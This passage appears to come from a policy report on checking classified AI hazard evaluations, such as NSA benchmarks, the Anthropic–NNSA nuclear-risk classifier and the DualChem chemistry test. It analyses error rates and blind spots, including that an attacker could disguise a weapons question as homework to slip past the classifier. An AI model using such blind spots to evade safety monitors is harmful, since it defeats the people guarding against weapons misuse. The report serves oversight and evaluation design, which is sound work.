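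The centres would be much less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. Under the proposal, the department would choose and pay the people who check a test that its own agency helps to write. The Federation sees the centres' existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, and these would help them start quickly. But a centre that hopes for further contracts may hesitate to report that its sponsor's test is wrong. Its staff may also have learned the subject from the same files as the NSA's staff, and would then tend to make the same mistakes.

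The final decision would stay with federal agencies, so the NSA could overrule an assessor that was right. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts were similarly overruled in the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes. An assessor would be a stronger check if it could send a written dissent to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material. De Mooy similarly suggests requiring somebody to notify Congress or an inspector general if the reviewing authority does not report as it should.

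A sponsor outside the Defense Department would also help. The Energy Department's national laboratories do classified work and take on projects for other agencies. Executive Order 14409 gives the Energy Department no part in the benchmark, so its laboratories could check the NSA's test without reviewing their own department's work. A nuclear test would be harder to check independently, because most people who can judge a bomb design work for the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. One laboratory could check another's test, but both would answer to the same department.

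Individual experts could also review the tests. The June memorandum directs officials to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. A university computer scientist in the reserve would not depend on the NSA for income. But many of the best candidates work for AI developers and could not fairly check a test required for their employers' models. The memorandum's public text gives the reserve no role in reviewing benchmarks.

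Whoever does the checking, the government could measure how well they do it by planting errors. Suppose officials hide 20 deliberate mistakes in a copy of the benchmark, and the assessor finds 15 of them along with 6 genuine ones. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the assessor has found three quarters of each, so the benchmark had about 8 genuine mistakes and 2 remain:

6 ÷ (15/20) = 8

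The government could publish these figures without revealing any question, and a poor result would show that the assessor was not competent. A good result would be weaker evidence, because officials can only plant errors they know about, such as a broken scoring rule or a mistyped answer. It would not show whether the assessor could catch an error that the officials themselves believe, such as one from a mistaken intelligence report that everyone involved trusts.

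## Ways to combine uncleared and cleared experts

A company or regulator that wants to use both cleared specialists and uncleared experts can combine them in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the cleared side receives | What the uncleared side receives | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screening, then review** | The few answers that uncleared experts could not settle | At most a verdict | Dangerous answers that the screeners discard |
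| **Shared indicators** | Test results to check | A list of warning signs, without the reasons | Detail that would give away a secret |
| **Regrading a sample** | Some of the answers that uncleared experts have graded | An estimate of their average error | Rare answers outside the sample |
| **Clearances for outsiders** | Colleagues with different training | Access to the files | The outsiders' freedom to publish |

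### Screening, then review

Screening by uncleared experts saves cleared specialists a lot of time. If a cleared specialist needs 20 minutes to read an answer, reading 200 takes about 67 hours. If uncleared experts pass on only 15 of them, the specialist needs five hours.

The question a company asks its screeners affects how many dangerous answers they discard. A baker who thinks malt syrup is nonsense will discard the answer that mentions it if she is asked whether the answer would work. She will pass it on if she is asked whether every claim in it is already in print, because she has never seen malt syrup in a recipe. The second question suits uncleared experts better because they know the open literature and don't have to guess at the secret.

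The screeners could still miss an answer that helps by choosing among published methods. Suppose the cookbooks did list malt syrup, as one of ten possible glazes, and the model told a beginner to use that one. Every claim would be in print, but the advice could save the beginner up to nine failed loaves. The screeners would also need to be told to forward any answer that picks one published method over the others without a published reason.

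Secrecy makes it hard for uncleared screeners to learn from their mistakes. If a cleared expert sends back an answer marked "dangerous", he more or less confirms to the screener that it is correct. With nuclear information, US rules could forbid even that much confirmation. The cleared expert would reveal less if he read a few hundred answers, including a sample of those the screeners discarded, and then reported only totals. The company would learn whether to trust its screeners, but the screeners would not learn what they had got wrong.

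The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives this kind of role to a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the EU's AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Members must have expertise in AI and be independent of AI developers, but the Act does not require them to hold a security clearance. Because an alert only starts an inquiry, the panel only has to justify a suspicion, which it can often do from public knowledge. But an expert in machine learning may know very little about nerve agents, and the Act does not give the panel access to member states' intelligence files.

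### The nuclear indicators

Cleared specialists can also write down what to look for and leave out the reasons. Anthropic and the NNSA have provided the most detailed public example. In April 2024 NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. The pilot later extended to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Axios reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests.

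According to Anthropic, the NNSA gave the company a list of nuclear risk indicators after a year of testing in a secure environment. The indicators help separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and they turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

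The two sides then had to check the classifier without the NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated more than 300 synthetic prompts, some harmful and some benign, based on examples from the NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

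In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2 per cent benign. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the errors as benign conversations labelled harmful, but was later corrected.

Anyone can work out the mix of prompts from these percentages. If *h* is the share that were harmful, then:

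0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962, so *h* ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300, that would be about 81 benign prompts and 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11. Overall accuracy depends on this mix. If only one prompt in ten had been harmful, the same classifier would have been 99.5 per cent accurate while still missing the same share of harmful prompts.

Eighty-one benign prompts are also too few to rule out false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 100 would have about a 44 per cent chance of flagging none of the 81. In real use, most of its flags would be wrong, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 are harmful. The classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 harmful ones, so only about 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

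Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms there were, but concludes that the classifier still performed well.

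Correcting these false alarms took only a knowledge of current events, which uncleared staff have. These staff are much less able to find harmful conversations that the classifier misses. A missed conversation is not flagged, so probably nobody reads it, and a reader without a clearance might not recognise the danger. Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier works in real use is that it flagged test queries from some of the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers' prompts were deliberately worrying, whereas an attacker could disguise a question as homework.

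The synthetic test has a related weakness, because Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's list of warning signs and the test from the NNSA's examples. If the agency left a sign out of the list to protect a secret, it probably left that sign out of the examples too, so a classifier could get a perfect score without being tested on it. The NNSA could measure how much the classifier misses as a result by writing 100 prompts that draw on classified knowledge, running a copy of the classifier on them in a secure building, and publishing only the number it missed.

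Some loss of detail is unavoidable. If the bakery gave a filter's designers a list with "malt syrup" on it, it would disclose the recipe. A vaguer indicator, such as "any glaze", would protect the secret better, but the filter would then also stop innocent people's questions about egg wash and melted butter. Anyone who read the list would still learn that the secret has to do with a glaze.

### Critics and politics

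Heidy Khlaaf objects that a filter against nuclear secrets has no purpose if the model never had access to them. Her objection also suggests that the NNSA's list may be incomplete. If the Claude models of 2024 knew no secrets and could not infer any, the testers would have found little, however well they questioned them. Their list could then reflect those models' limits and omit ways in which a more capable model might help. The findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

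A good reply to part of Khlaaf's objection is that a classifier can catch someone looking for help with a bomb whether or not the model can give it, and will already be running when a more capable model arrives. This justifies having a classifier, but it doesn't show that the list this one is based on is complete. Her doubt will remain reasonable until the NNSA publishes a result from prompts that Anthropic did not help to write.

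A written list can reach more developers than the specialists who wrote it could work with directly. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. Those developers could then have some protection without the NNSA first spending a year with each of them.

But the list will go out of date as models improve, and only the NNSA can say which classified concerns a new version should reflect. Updating it therefore requires the NNSA and Anthropic to keep working together. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous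 weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its use of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

In August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the government-wide restrictions. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to treat the company as a supply chain risk, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains. The NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, so the California ruling probably matters more for the nuclear work. But that ruling does not require the NNSA to work with Anthropic. The dispute put the nuclear tests at risk even though it had nothing to do with their quality.

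Anthropic at least published figures that outsiders can examine. The voluntary government reviews under Executive Order 14409 may produce none, because neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review of his company's Astra model "productive", but uncleared experts can't learn from that what the reviewers looked for.

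### A chemistry test from uncleared experts

CAISSI, a federal testing centre, has tried a test for chemical hazards that seems to rely on public knowledge. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions and the first product of its partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

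Judging by the available description, DualChem is probably a test of public chemistry. FedScoop describes the people who worked on it by their expertise, not by any clearance, and attributes none of the questions to classified sources. Secret knowledge may still have influenced the test indirectly. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government has expertise on risk. Officials could have used knowledge from classified work to suggest topics without disclosing anything.

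DualChem uses realistic questions that could have a good or bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein, whereas most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Their judgements of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

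The accuracy scores alone do not measure uplift, which also depends on how well a novice with a search engine would do. The comparison of severity ratings depends more on what the experts know than the accuracy scores do. If a question concerns a method that a state programme secretly found to work, uncleared experts may have rated it too low, and a model that rated it higher would seem wrong. Cleared chemists could look for such cases by re-rating some of the 600 questions.

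Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This protects the test without classifying it. If the questions are unclassified, Scale could ask a foreign toxicologist to check them for mistakes under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The NSA could not do that with its classified hacking tasks.

### Regrading a sample

A company can measure how far uncleared grades differ from cleared ones without asking cleared specialists to read everything. Suppose uncleared experts grade 200 answers from 0 to 12. Cleared specialists regrade 30 of them, which the company picks at random, without seeing the original grades. The uncleared grades turn out to be 0.8 points lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95 per cent interval for the average bias is:

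0.8 ± 1.96 × 1.5/√30, or about 0.3 to 1.3 points

The uncleared experts therefore probably grade lower than cleared specialists would, but the right correction could be anywhere from a third of a point to more than a full point. The cleared specialists would have to regrade about 120 answers to halve the width of this interval.

Different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average. The two groups might have agreed on 23 of the 30 answers, while the uncleared experts graded the other seven 3.5 points too low because each contained a secret. The average difference would still be about 0.8 and the standard deviation about 1.5. If the company then added 0.8 to all 200 grades, it would make the correct grades slightly too high and leave the grades for answers containing secrets 2.7 points too low. The cleared specialists should report how many grades they changed by one point, two points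 and so on, which they can normally do without identifying the answers.

A random sample can easily miss the answer that matters most. If just one of the 200 answers contains a secret that would change the company's decision, a sample of 30 has only a 15 per cent chance of including it. If there are five such answers, the sample will still miss all of them about 44 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of reading a single decisive answer, the cleared specialists would need to regrade 190 answers, and reading all 200 would take little more work.

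The company can improve its chances by asking the uncleared experts where they were unsure. Suppose they identify 40 answers with something in them that they could not check. The company sends the cleared specialists 20 of these and 10 of the other 160. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the decisive answer is one of the 40, the chance that a cleared specialist reads it is now:

0.8 × 20/40 + 0.2 × 10/160 ≈ 41 per cent

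This takes no extra time, and it does no harm if the experts' doubts are worthless. If the decisive answer is no more likely to be in the group of 40 than anywhere else, the chance is still 15 per cent. The method does worse than a random sample only if the experts tend to be confident about the answers they have misjudged. If the decisive answer is certain to be among the 160, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, so the company should keep sending some of the answers that nobody doubted. When it estimates the average bias from this uneven sample, it also has to weight the two groups by their size.

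All these figures treat the cleared grade as correct. If cleared specialists mark an answer as alarming whenever they recognise something classified, some of the 0.8-point difference is their error. To check, two cleared specialists could grade the same 30 answers separately. If their grades differ from each other's as much as from the uncleared experts', the company has no good reason to correct anybody's grades by 0.8. Agreement between them would be more reassuring, though both could have picked up the same mistake from the same file.

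### Clearances for outside experts

The government can also give outsiders access to the files themselves, even if only for a single project. A formerly cleared expert is often the quickest to bring in, if an agency can restore his eligibility without a new investigation. However, a retired weapons designer may share the assumptions of the former colleagues whose work he would check. A university chemist who has never worked for the government is more likely to question those assumptions, but she may wait months for her clearance.

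An expert who has read the files is not allowed to publish her full reasons, and she can no longer serve as an uncleared expert, even after the project ends. If all panel members read the same reports, their mistakes may become more alike, which raises *r* in the formula for a panel's error.

An agency can learn more from giving an expert a clearance if she grades the AI model's answers beforehand. She could grade 50 answers using public knowledge, read the classified files, and then grade the same answers again. Comparing her two sets of grades is a fairer test of the effect of access than comparing a university chemist's grades with a government chemist's, because the two chemists differ in training as well as access.

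An expert might change some of her grades only because she had a second look. The agency could allow for this by clearing twenty outsiders and randomly choosing ten to get the files at first, while the other ten get only extra time. Amazon's study of attack plans had no such comparison. If grades rose 0.8 points more in the group that read the files, the files would be the most likely explanation, but with only ten people in each group, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

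The agency could run the comparison separately for each hazard and publish how many grades the files changed. If the files changed many grades on nuclear answers but few on radiological ones, the agency would have evidence for assigning its scarce cleared specialists mainly to nuclear work.
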